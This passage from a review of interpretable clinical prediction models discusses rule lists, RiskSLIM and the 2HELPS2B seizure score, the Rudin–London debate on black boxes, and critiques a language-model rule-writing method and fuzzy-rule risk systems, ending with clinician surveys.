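The single list clearly beat CHADS2, but it had the advantage of learning from the same database that supplied the test patients. CHADS2 came from a different group of patients, and Letham and colleagues did not test their list elsewhere. The list's lead nearly disappeared when they analysed men separately (0.738 against 0.730).

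For these patients, averaging many lists raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775, but no one can read the average as a list of rules. The lists from the five rounds of cross-validation overlapped considerably, which suggests that they are stable.

### Finding good whole-number scores

Doctors can add up points like those of CHADS2 in their heads. Such a score can be a logistic regression whose weights are small whole numbers, with the total converted into a risk by

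risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(constant + points))).

Ustun and Rudin show that a point score made the obvious way, by fitting an ordinary regression and rounding its weights, can be badly wrong. Suppose three findings each have a weight of 0.4. A patient with all three has 3.3 times the odds of a patient with none, but rounding turns every weight into 0 and removes the effect. Some developers avoid this by scaling up the weights before rounding, so that the largest is 5. However, raising a weight from 1 to 5 raises its effect on the odds from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 148. The scaled score may still rank patients well, but its predicted risks are far too extreme.

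Their method, RiskSLIM, looks directly for the best whole-number weights. It minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of findings used),

where sᵢ is patient i's total, including the constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the patient has the condition and −1 if not. The sum is small when patients with the condition have high totals and the others have low ones. C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to drop one finding.

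With 20 findings and weights from −5 to 5, there are 11²⁰ possible scores, or about 670 billion billion. The program divides them into groups and calculates a limit that no score in a group can beat. To do this quickly, it replaces the curved error function with flat planes that touch it from below. If a group's limit is worse than the best score found so far, the program discards the whole group without examining its members. Once no remaining group could contain a better score, the best one found is provably the best for those records. Designers can add requirements, such as using at most five findings, and measure exactly how much each one reduces accuracy.

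Ustun and Rudin tested RiskSLIM on six public datasets, allowing five findings and 20 minutes of computing. It proved that it had found the best score on two of them. One was a breast cancer dataset with 961 records:

| Method | Average gap between predicted and observed risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | 5.0% | 0.843 |
| Rounding | 10.5% | 0.832 |
| Stretching, then rounding | 16.2% | 0.846 |

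RiskSLIM's main benefit here was calibration, since all three scores ranked patients about equally well.

### A seizure score and its test at other hospitals

Critically ill patients can have seizures without visible convulsions. Doctors detect these with continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, but the equipment and staff are expensive. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a score that estimates who is at risk. They allowed it at most six variables and called the result 2HELPS2B:

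| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure | 2 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both sides | 1 |
| Repeating patterns faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

The constant is −3, so a patient with three points has a risk of 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 50%. Two points give a risk of 27%, and four give 73%.

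The records came from 4,772 patients at three US hospitals. The article reports 5,427 EEG sessions, but the counts for the individual scores add up to 5,742, and the reported percentages fit that larger number. The digits in 5,427 may be in the wrong order. Seizures occurred in 719 sessions.

In cross-validation, 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819. An ordinary regression with the same limits and coefficients rounded to whole numbers reached 0.821, but its average calibration error was 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B. Without rounding or a limit on the number of variables, the regression used 21 variables and reached 0.837. As with the stroke list, the short model's AUC was about 0.02 lower.

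Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, then tested the unchanged score on 2,111 new patients at five US hospitals and one in Brussels:

| Score | Predicted risk | Seizures, original patients | Seizures, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
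| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804 (95% confidence interval 0.781 to 0.825). The average calibration error was 4.0%, within the researchers' 5% target, although its interval ran from 2.8% to 6.2%. This is good evidence that the score works outside the hospitals that produced it, especially since 22% of the new patients had seizures, compared with 13% of the original patients. The score underestimates the risk for patients with two points by about seven percentage points in both groups.

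In the main test, the researchers calculated each score from the entire recording, so some of the patterns could have appeared after the seizure they were supposed to predict. They therefore repeated the calculation with only the first hour of EEG, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. Seizures later occurred in 3.1% of patients with no points, 12.0% of those with one and 26.6% of those with two or more. The researchers recommend stopping monitoring after an hour for patients with no points and no earlier seizures, and continuing it for at least 12 hours for those with one point and at least 24 hours for those with two or more.

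A doctor can easily check the total score but needs a specialist to check the patterns that were scored, because only a trained reader can recognise them.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin, a co-author of the stroke list, RiskSLIM and the original seizure study, uses results like these to argue that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models. The argument has four premises:

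- For tables of meaningful measurements, a readable model can usually match a black box.
- Explanations added to a black box afterwards are unreliable.
- People can check and correct a readable model more easily than a black box.
- When mistakes are costly, a readable model is worth the extra work.

Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box for accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by examining the models to find and correct errors in the data.

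Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that an accurate simple model exists. Finite data rarely identify one best model, and many different models may come within, say, 1% of the best accuracy. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This would also explain why small changes in the data can produce quite different decision trees. Rudin regards that as an advantage, because experts can choose the tree that makes most sense to them. But if the trees are equally accurate, the experts have no evidence that the one they prefer describes the disease correctly. The argument also shows only that a simple model is likely to exist, and it may weaken as datasets grow, since more data can rule out more of the models that were almost as accurate as the best.

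The studies above mostly support the premise. The readable model was slightly better than its best competitor for pneumonia and about 0.02 worse for stroke and seizures. A difference of 0.02 means ranking two more of every hundred pairs of patients wrongly, and whether that matters depends on the decision.

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used a black-box model to improve a readable one. They predicted falls and related injuries among 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland, 8,489 of whom had one within a year. They first trained a random survival forest and used SHAP to see which inputs mattered and how. Based on the results, they redesigned a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. They dropped 15 of 59 inputs, used curves for four others, including age and frailty, and let the effect of age vary with conditions such as osteoporosis.

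The researchers measured accuracy with the C-index, which resembles the AUC but also accounts for when each event happened. The redesigned model scored 0.719 and the original 0.715. The difference of 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007) is probably real but very small. The hints helped more when they started from all 409 available inputs, raising the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722 and reducing the number of parameters from 423 to 129.

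The study's abstract compares Cox models only with one another and gives no score for the forest, so these figures cannot show whether the readable model matched the black box, as Rudin's premise implies it should. The redesigned model, with 70 parameters, is also much harder to read than a seven-line list.

Rudin's premise is harder to apply to images and free text because they do not come as a table of meaningful measurements. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images and that interpretability is harder to define there. One proposed solution is a neural network that compares parts of an image with typical parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. However, the network shows which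 parts it matched but not why, and a radiologist may need to know whether it compared the shape of a shadow or the brightness of the scan.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in which MAI-DxO, an AI system, and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. No readable system can handle such a wide range of written cases. MYCIN also asked questions, but only about the infections its builders had covered, and it needed about 500 rules for those. The premise that readable models can match black boxes therefore holds reasonably well for risk scores based on a few dozen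 recorded facts, but not for open-ended diagnosis.

### Reading a model or testing it

Rudin objects to post hoc explanations because they can misdescribe the model. Maps that highlight the important parts of an image can also look almost the same for different labels of the same picture, such as "husky" and "flute" in one of Rudin's examples. But an imperfect explanation can still expose a mistake. Rudin accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed that one neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine. The Scottish study avoids much of the danger of a misleading explanation because the researchers used the explanation only to design a Cox model, which they then tested separately.

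The asthma rule is the best evidence that readable models are easier for people to correct. Rudin adds that users need to know what a model leaves out so that they can allow for it. For example, a doctor can see that 2HELPS2B leaves out head injuries, but may not know whether a secret model includes them. Short models also make typing errors less likely. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 6% of forms with six entries.

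The philosopher Alex John London (2019) disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still do not fully understand lithium. Doctors often have reliable evidence that a treatment works without a reliable account of why. London therefore thinks regulators should demand careful testing of a model's accuracy for a particular use, and that preferring a less accurate model because people can explain it would be a mistake.

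This is a strong argument against requiring explanations for their own sake. A readable model may also give false reassurance, since a plausible rule can be wrong, and the 1990s project overlooked the chest pain pattern. However, the asthma case shows how demanding the testing would have to be. A high AUC on old records would have counted in the network's favour. To discover the danger, researchers would have had to test what happened when doctors followed the network's advice, and asthmatic patients could have died in that trial. Drug trials also expose people to unknown risks, but researchers would normally remove a danger they could find beforehand by reading the model. Models also change less predictably than drugs when they move between hospitals, and a model's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment.

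London and Rudin therefore disagree most when a black box is more accurate in a proper trial. If MAI-DxO's advantage on simulated cases carried over to real patients, rejecting it because nobody can follow its reasoning would lead to more wrong diagnoses. When an interpretable model is about as accurate as the black box, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more computing and more medical expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to construct a score by hand before RiskSLIM helped. Software has made constructing scores easier, but someone still has to clean the records, choose meaningful variables and question strange results. For the pneumonia model, that meant investigating why nobody in the records had a normal heart rate. A team using a black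 box ought to do this work too, though it can more easily skip it.

Companies also have less reason to pay for the work because they can hardly charge for each use of a score that fits on a card. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Rudin also considers two possible legal requirements. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The other, weaker requirement would make developers report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Rudin warns that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

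The ban would not affect MAI-DxO, because no readable system performs as well. Its effect on stroke prediction would depend on whether a regulator treated AUCs of 0.756 and 0.774 as equal. Under the reporting requirement, the regulator would not have to decide this, and hospitals would see both numbers.

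## Clinical rules written by a language model

The algorithms behind the stroke list and the seizure score use no medical knowledge, so they need thousands of records to find reliable rules. MYCIN's experts had that knowledge but needed years to turn it into rules. A language model has been trained on a great deal of medical text and can write a rule in seconds. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write and revise clinical rules as a computer program. The finished program runs without the language model and always gives the same answer for the same measurements.

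Medical Heuristic Learning (MHL) works in four steps:

1. Ordinary statistical software summarises the training records. For each variable, it lists figures such as the average, the range and the strength of the link with the outcome.
2. The language model receives this summary and a description of each variable. It fills in a table with a clinical reason for each link, a suggested threshold and a rating of the evidence as high, medium or low.
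3. From the summary and the table, it writes version 0, a Python function that takes a patient's measurements and returns 1 (ill) or 0 (not ill). Each branch of the function must include a comment giving its medical reason or purpose.
4. Software runs the function on the training patients and reports the errors to the language model, which makes a small change and explains it. The change may adjust one or two thresholds or weights, or add or remove up to two rules. If the previous change caused new errors, the model has to fix those first.

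The system repeats the last step many times. It keeps every valid version, with its scores and the reason for the change, and chooses the final version by its scores on a separate validation set.

### From version 0 to version 9

In one example, Xu and colleagues predicted which patients would die within 28 days, using a training set of 3,000 patients from the Critical Care Information Database (CCID), a private collection of intensive care records. Version 0 had a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.15. In a group of 1,000 patients, half of whom died, it would have flagged 475 of the 500 who died and 425 of the 500 who survived.

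The first few revisions mainly reduced false alarms. Later ones slightly adjusted the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and the system selected version 9. Over three runs with this many training patients, the final programs had an average sensitivity of 0.785 and specificity of 0.625. In the same group of 1,000, they would flag about 390 of the patients who died and about 190 of the survivors.

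A reviewer can compare any two versions line by line and read why the language model made each change. Neither MYCIN's rule base nor a trained ANFIS came with such a record. However, nine small revisions can alter up to 18 thresholds, so the final program may differ considerably from the one the medical table supported.

### The comparison with CORELS

The researchers also used UK Biobank, a large British health study, to identify people with depression from substances in their blood. They used MIMIC, a public intensive care database, to predict deaths. For UK Biobank and CCID, they varied the training set from 10 to 3,000 people and averaged the results of three runs. The validation and test sets each had 1,000 people, half of whom had the outcome.

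They compared MHL with ten other methods, including logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which, like the pneumonia model, adds up readable curves. The method most similar to MHL was CORELS, which also produces explicit rules.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed CORELS to find the best short rule list for a set of records. Rudin was one of them. Like a Bayesian Rule List, a CORELS list uses the first rule that fits the patient, but it gives a class where the Bayesian list gives a risk. CORELS minimises

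share of patients misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to correct the classification of at least one patient in 100 to be worth including.

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) describes how CORELS starts from a set of candidate rules and arranges the possible lists as a tree, in which lists with the same opening rules share a branch. Like RiskSLIM, it discards any branch that cannot contain a better list than the best found so far. For example, with 1,000 patients and a λ of 0.01, it can reject any list containing a rule that applies to fewer than ten patients, because such a rule can't correct enough errors to offset the penalty for adding it. Angelino and colleagues report that, on datasets with thousands of records, CORELS usually finds the best list in seconds and proves that it is the best within about ten minutes.

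The rule list that best fits the training records may not be the best for new patients. With ten training patients and the same λ, a rule that corrects one error lowers the misclassified share by 0.1 and adds a penalty of only 0.01. CORELS will therefore accept rules that fit a single patient by chance. A language model can avoid some of these rules by using prior medical knowledge, for example that a high lactate level is a bad sign in intensive care.

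With ten training patients, MHL scored an F1 of 0.623 on UK Biobank and 0.685 on CCID, while CORELS scored 0.411 and 0.520. MHL scored higher than CORELS at every training set size, but several other methods overtook MHL as the training sets grew. With 3,000 people from UK Biobank, the boosted-tree program LightGBM scored 0.688 and MHL 0.621.

MHL used more data than the figure of ten patients suggests. It chose among its versions by their scores on the validation set of 1,000 more patients with known outcomes, so a hospital with records of only ten patients could not make that choice.

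### Calling everyone ill

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill. It is their harmonic mean, which equals

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of ill patients flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of ill patients missed. Healthy patients whom the program correctly leaves unflagged do not appear in the formula.

This makes F1 easy to raise on a test set in which half the people are ill. A program that flags all 1,000 people finds all 500 who are ill and raises 500 false alarms, so its F1 is 1,000 / 1,500 = 0.667. A program that flags nobody is equally useless but has an F1 of 0. In the first version of the article by Xu and colleagues, LightGBM flagged nobody in UK Biobank after training on ten people and scored 0. In the enlarged version, it flagged everyone and scored 0.667. Xu and colleagues point out that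 this score reflects a failure, and they leave LightGBM out of the ranking for ten patients.

MHL's own F1 scores look much weaker against the same baseline of calling everyone depressed. On UK Biobank they were between 0.587 and 0.623, below the baseline at every training size. On CCID they were between 0.685 and 0.728, at most 0.06 above it.

MHL's advantage over CORELS with ten people from UK Biobank came mostly from flagging more of the test group, about 75% compared with about 40%. Flagging people at random at those rates would give F1 scores of about 0.60 and 0.44, and that difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the F1 gap between the two methods. MHL classified 53.3% of the people correctly, barely better than chance, and logistic regression classified 55.5% correctly.

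With ten patients from CCID, MHL was 64.1% accurate, compared with 58.2% for the next best method, EBM. This is the study's best evidence that a language model's medical knowledge can make up for missing data, although the validation patients also helped.

The advantage disappeared quickly as the training sets grew. Because the test sets were half ill, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing gives 50%:

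| Database | Training patients | F1, MHL | F1, CORELS | Accuracy, MHL | Accuracy, CORELS | Accuracy, EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 100 | 0.587 | 0.557 | 54.8% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| UK Biobank | 1,000 | 0.603 | 0.571 | 58.3% | 60.2% | 63.0% |
| UK Biobank | 3,000 | 0.621 | 0.499 | 56.1% | 59.8% | 65.2% |
| CCID | 100 | 0.710 | 0.680 | 70.0% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| CCID | 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.672 | 70.8% | 71.2% | 76.5% |
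| CCID | 3,000 | 0.727 | 0.670 | 70.5% | 71.3% | 73.9% |

MHL has a higher F1 than CORELS but lower accuracy in every row. EBM, which doctors can also read, beats MHL by two to nine percentage points. The study therefore gives no reason to replace existing readable methods in a hospital with records of at least a hundred patients.

### New variables and lopsided training data

The MIMIC experiment tested whether MHL could adapt when hospitals change what they record. Doctors used to define sepsis partly by SIRS, a set of signs of inflammation, and now use SOFA, a score for organ failure. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 patients with the SIRS variables, then adapted it to the SOFA variables with only 40 new patients. MHL adapted by giving the language model its previous program and a list of the variables that had changed.

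These are some of the results after adaptation, with a program that flags everyone added for comparison:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHL | 89.1% | 28.7% | 0.685 | 58.9% |
| Everyone flagged | 100% | 0% | 0.667 | 50.0% |
| LightGBM | 66.1% | 63.5% | 0.652 | 64.8% |
| Simple neural network | 64.5% | 66.4% | 0.651 | 65.5% |
| EBM | 65.5% | 60.8% | 0.637 | 63.2% |

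MHL had the highest F1 and the lowest accuracy of the seven models in this experiment. A program that flags every patient would have had the second-highest F1. In a group of 1,000 patients, half of whom died, MHL would flag about 123 more of the dying patients than the neural network, but also about 188 more of the survivors. A hospital might accept this if missing a dying patient is much worse than a false alarm. But it could also lower the neural network's cut-off to flag more patients, and the study doesn't compare the models at equal sensitivity.

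MHL's accuracy did not benefit from the earlier program either. It was 59.1% when MHL started afresh with the 40 new patients, slightly higher than the 58.9% it reached by adapting. The neural network's earlier training raised its accuracy from 57.6% to 65.5%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that MHL's higher F1 came from flagging more patients. They still see signs that MHL retained its earlier knowledge, because its accuracy hardly changed between the two stages while the other models lost some. But MHL started at 59.3% and the others at about 66%, so the others had more accuracy to lose. When the variables changed, the neural network's F1 fell from 0.620 to 0.290 in the first version of the article, but only from 0.655 to 0.651 in the enlarged version.

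MHL looks more robust in a separate experiment with imbalanced training data. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 CCID patients, with one death for every 50 survivors, then tested them on groups in which half the patients had died. Over three runs, MHL flagged 1,140 of the 1,500 patients who died and 616 of the 1,500 survivors. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, flagged 23 of the patients who died and no survivors.

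XGBoost failed partly because of the cut-off. A model trained on patients of whom 2% died will rarely predict a risk above 50%, even if it ranks patients well. The researchers did not correct for this in the models other than MHL. MHL had instructions not to put almost everyone in one class, and a balanced validation set for choosing a version. It still flagged about 97% of the UK Biobank test group after training on 3,000 people at the same one-to-fifty ratio.

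### A class without a probability

The finished program returns only 1 or 0, so it can't rank one flagged patient above another. Its AUC is therefore the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as with the malnutrition models. For the CCID programs trained on 1,000 patients, that average is 0.708. A graded output would normally give a higher AUC.

The program also doesn't predict a risk, so nobody can check its calibration. It gives the same answer for a patient who barely meets one rule and a patient who meets them all. In the balanced CCID test set, about 68% of flagged patients died. In a unit where one patient in ten dies, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only about 19% of flagged patients die, and the F1 would fall from 0.73 to about 0.31. A doctor there might wrongly assume that a flagged patient will probably die.

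A probability would also let the software leave unclear cases to a doctor, whereas MHL has to classify everyone. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that give a probability for each level of urgency. The best one reached an AUC of 0.87 for recognising emergencies from a few early answers in a symptom-checking app. If the app accepted an error rate of 5%, the model could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies and continue questioning the rest.

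This would be fairly easy to change, because the instructions already allow the language model to write a program that adds up points and applies a cut-off. If the program returned the total instead, researchers could work out the observed risk for each total, as they did for the seizure score. They would still need to check those risks in new patients. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 triage studies, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) found that many prediction models lacked adequate reporting of calibration and external validation. They warn that a good AUC does not show that a model is ready for clinical use.

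### Whose rules are they?

Users who doubted a MYCIN rule could ask the physician who wrote it, but they can't question the language model that wrote an MHL rule in the same way. The rule's thresholds come partly from medical texts the model learned from and partly from the training records, and the two sources are hard to separate.

Xu and colleagues tested how much each source contributes by withholding the statistical summary, the table of medical knowledge, or both. The accuracy on CCID was:

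| Information given to the language model | 10 training patients | 3,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.0% | 55.4% |
| Medical table only | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Statistical summary only | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| Both | 64.1% | 70.5% |

The model needed both the statistics and the medical table when it was trained on ten patients. With 3,000 patients, adding the medical table to the statistics did not improve accuracy. The accuracy of the rules for large training sets therefore comes mostly from the records, even though every branch has a medical comment.

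The choice of language model also affects how many patients the rules flag. With the same method on UK Biobank, programs written by GPT-5.5 flagged about 85% of the test group as depressed, while those written by Gemini 3.1-Pro flagged about 61%. Of the seven configurations tested, GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 (0.664) but the lowest accuracy (54.5%), and Gemini had the highest accuracy (60.6%). A hospital that switched from one model to the other would change how readily its patients are labelled as depressed, without any doctor deciding that it should. More reasoning effort did not consistently help, although a stronger model might write better rules.

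The medical reasons need particular care because the language model receives the statistics before it writes the reasons. If it had received the pneumonia records behind the asthma rule, it might have identified the pattern as an effect of intensive care, or it might have added a comment beside the rule with a plausible reason why asthma protects patients. Xu and colleagues argue that testing on patients exposes implausible rules because these cause errors. That works for a threshold the model has made up, but the asthma rule improves accuracy on past records, so the feedback would favour keeping it.

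Checking an MHL program would take both a clinician and a programmer. The clinician would have to compare each threshold with a guideline or published study, and would have to find these sources because the medical table has no column for references. The programmer would have to confirm that each branch does what its comment describes, because the automatic checks cover the code's syntax and the function's name but not whether the comments are accurate. The version history would help both by showing which thresholds the model changed only to correct errors in the training set.

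Researchers could also test the medical reasoning directly by reversing a well-known association in the training data, so that low blood pressure appears to protect patients, and checking whether the language model flags the reversal or generates an explanation for it. Repeating the process many times would show which rules recur. Even then, a clinician could check the intensive care rules much more easily than the UK Biobank ones, because few doctors know what counts as a high level of most of the substances measured in that study.

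### Decision trees for patients who have fainted

Another 2026 system uses language models to prepare the data and a conventional algorithm to produce the rules. Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis in the emergency department*, studied 266 patients who had come to three hospitals after fainting (syncope). Doctors need to find out quickly whether the cause is in the heart or blood vessels, because patients with such causes are in the most danger. The researchers trained two decision trees on a dataset augmented by language models. One tree classifies the cause, and the other predicts adverse events within 30 days. Doctors could read the trees alongside automatically generated clinical reports.

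The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and actual classes when both are coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TN is the number of healthy patients left unflagged. An MCC of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than chance. Flagging everyone makes the numerator and denominator both 0, in which case the MCC is set to 0 by convention. On MIMIC, MHL's MCC is about 0.22 and the simple neural network's is about 0.31, although MHL has the higher F1.

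The syncope trees had an MCC of 0.574 for the cause and 0.434 for adverse events. If half the patients had the condition, and sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would be about 79% for the cause and 72% for adverse events. If only one patient in ten had an adverse event, and the two were still equal, an MCC of 0.434 would require about 81% for both. Because the sensitivity and specificity behind an MCC depend on how common the condition is, doctors would learn more from the four counts in the formula than from the MCC alone.

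The higher score for the cause may partly reflect shared information, as in the headache study, because two experienced investigators classified each patient from the emergency department's reports. The true cause is also often uncertain. *Machine Learning and Syncope Management in the ED* notes that the history, examination and heart tracing identify a cause in at most about half of patients, and that many remain undiagnosed after extensive tests. Adverse events within 30 days are a firmer test, because they happen after the prediction and don't depend on how anyone reads the report.

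A doctor can follow the tree but can't see from it how the language models influenced the training data. The language model's contribution is easier to inspect in MHL because it consists of written rules and recorded changes. Augmentation also leaves the number of real patients at 266, however many records or details the language models add.

*A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, combined rules based on medical knowledge with XGBoost. Adding the rules raised the AUC for adverse events from 0.73 to 0.81, and the researchers described the model's calibration as acceptable. The newer, more readable system has an MCC of 0.434, which is a different measure from AUC, so these scores do not show whether it predicts adverse events as well as the older one.

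## What clinicians and regulators do with readable rules

Most of the studies so far tested rules on patient records without showing the rules to doctors, so even good results don't establish whether readable rules help the people meant to use them. A few recent studies have asked clinicians directly. Readability also matters to regulators, because US law treats some software more leniently if a professional can check the reasons for its advice.

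### Twelve readable rules feeding a black box

Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, describe a system for estimating risk in pregnancy in Bangladesh. They trained it on a public dataset of 1,014 records that include each woman's age, blood pressure, blood sugar, temperature and heart rate. Twelve fuzzy rules in a Mamdani system turn some of these measurements into a risk score from 0 to 100, using the centre-of-gravity method. The score is one of eight inputs to XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. The researchers say they based the rules on established obstetric guidelines, but they name none and print only a few of the rules.

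The fuzzy score alone is a weak guide to risk. Its rank correlation with the women's actual risk level is 0.298, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. If there were only two, equally common risk levels, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.67. With 1,014 records, even a correlation of 0.07 would be statistically significant, yet Yesmin and colleagues take the p-value (below 0.0001) as confirmation that the rules capture clinically relevant patterns.

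The complete model does much better, with an accuracy of 88.67% and an AUC of 0.970. It beat six other models by 2.46 percentage points. These percentages are consistent with 180 correct classifications in a test set of 203 records, and a lead of five records. The researchers don't report how the model performs without the fuzzy score, a comparison that would show what the rules contribute.

They point out instead that SHAP ranked the fuzzy score third among the eight inputs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program calculates the score from measurements that XGBoost already has. Without the score, the trees could use blood pressure and blood sugar directly and might do just as well.

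The input that SHAP ranked first is more worrying. It is a synthetic score for access to healthcare in each of Bangladesh's eight divisions, which Yesmin and colleagues created from public health statistics and added to the records. A score unrelated to the individual women should have ranked near the bottom. Its first place suggests that the way they assigned it revealed something about the risk levels. They interpret the ranking as evidence that social conditions shape maternal risk, which is very likely true, but a synthetic variable can't be evidence for it.

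Only part of the system is interpretable. A doctor with the full list of rules could work out the fuzzy score by hand, but XGBoost then combines that score with seven other inputs in at least 400 trees, each with up to 32 endpoints. If the rules gave a woman a score of 80 because her blood pressure was high, but XGBoost classified her as low-risk, the rules on the screen would explain the score but not the classification. Such conflicts are probably common, since the model's predictions follow the actual risk closely and the fuzzy score does not. To explain the classification, the doctor has only SHAP and LIME, which provide the kind of post hoc explanation that Rudin warns against.

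### What 14 clinicians preferred

Yesmin and colleagues also surveyed 14 health professionals in Bangladesh, all with less than five years of experience. Each saw three invented or typical cases online and chose between three ways of explaining the result:

| Explanation | Low-risk case | Medium-risk case | High-risk case | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, SHAP and the patient's measurements | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 (71%) |
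| SHAP only | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 (24%) |
| Risk score with little context | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 (5%) |

Clinicians clearly preferred the fullest explanation, but the reason is uncertain. That version also showed the patient's measurements, and clinicians named seeing measurements and risk together as one of its most useful features. They might have been nearly as happy with SHAP and the measurements, without any rules. The fullest explanation also had its smallest lead in the high-risk case, where a mistake would do the most harm.

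Clinicians in the survey gave the explanations average clarity ratings of 3.14, 3.14 and 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the midpoint. In 23 of 42 answers (55%), they said they would trust the explanation in practice, and in six they said they would not. These responses do not show how well clinicians understood the explanations, because the survey did not test whether the rules helped anyone judge a case correctly or notice a wrong prediction.

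The clinicians complained mostly about other things. They said the system lacked the patient's obstetric history, the stage of pregnancy and any information about the baby. Of the 14 clinicians, half named internet connections as a barrier to using the system, half named integration with existing systems, and only two named trust. MYCIN's builders had also found that how well a program fitted into the working day mattered more than whether it could explain its reasoning.

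### Nurses and a table of their own decisions

Fuzzy rules can also describe what staff already do. *Evaluation of a Decision Mining Tool for Nursing Quality Improvement* (Berkhout, Leenen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a program that searches records of past decisions for the rules and thresholds behind them. The program uses a fuzzy classifier and displays the result as a decision table. A hospital could compare the table with its written protocol to see where practice differs. The demonstration used synthetic data on when patients were ready to go home.

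Five nurses who worked on quality improvement at a Dutch hospital discussed the program for about 75 minutes and rated it on scales from 1 to 7. They expected it to be useful and gave it scores of 5 to 7 for improving patient care. Their decisions to change a protocol were based mostly on having met the same problem several times, and they thought data could help them justify such changes.

The nurses were more worried about reading the output. One would not take the table into a review before understanding what the data represented. Another said that colleagues "can already panic over Excel". The nurses mostly blamed the complexity of the data, not the design of the program. The usual measures of readability, which count rules and conditions, would not capture this difficulty. A nurse can understand every line of a discharge table and still not know whether a strange threshold reflects good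 judgement, missing records or a busy week on the ward.

The nurses also objected to any use of the program for monitoring staff. All five gave low scores, from 1 to 3, to the statement that using the tool seemed like a good idea, yet scored their willingness to recommend it at 5 to 7. Berkhout and colleagues explain this mismatch by the objection to monitoring. Fear of surveillance may be part of the reason, but it would presumably have lowered the nurses' willingness to recommend the tool as well. Some of them may have misread the question.

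Five people at one hospital can't represent nurses in general, and the program's main developer led the discussion. The most useful finding is that the nurses imagined reading such rules in quality meetings, with time to argue about them, and not while caring for a patient.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in guidance on how to use a result and act on it within their existing work. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an error.

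These interviews were about AI decision support in general, so they don't show how clinicians would react to a short list of rules. But they suggest that the rule "IF pressure is high, THEN preeclampsia, weight 0.520" leaves out what a doctor most wants to know, which is whether to order a urine test.

### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the model?

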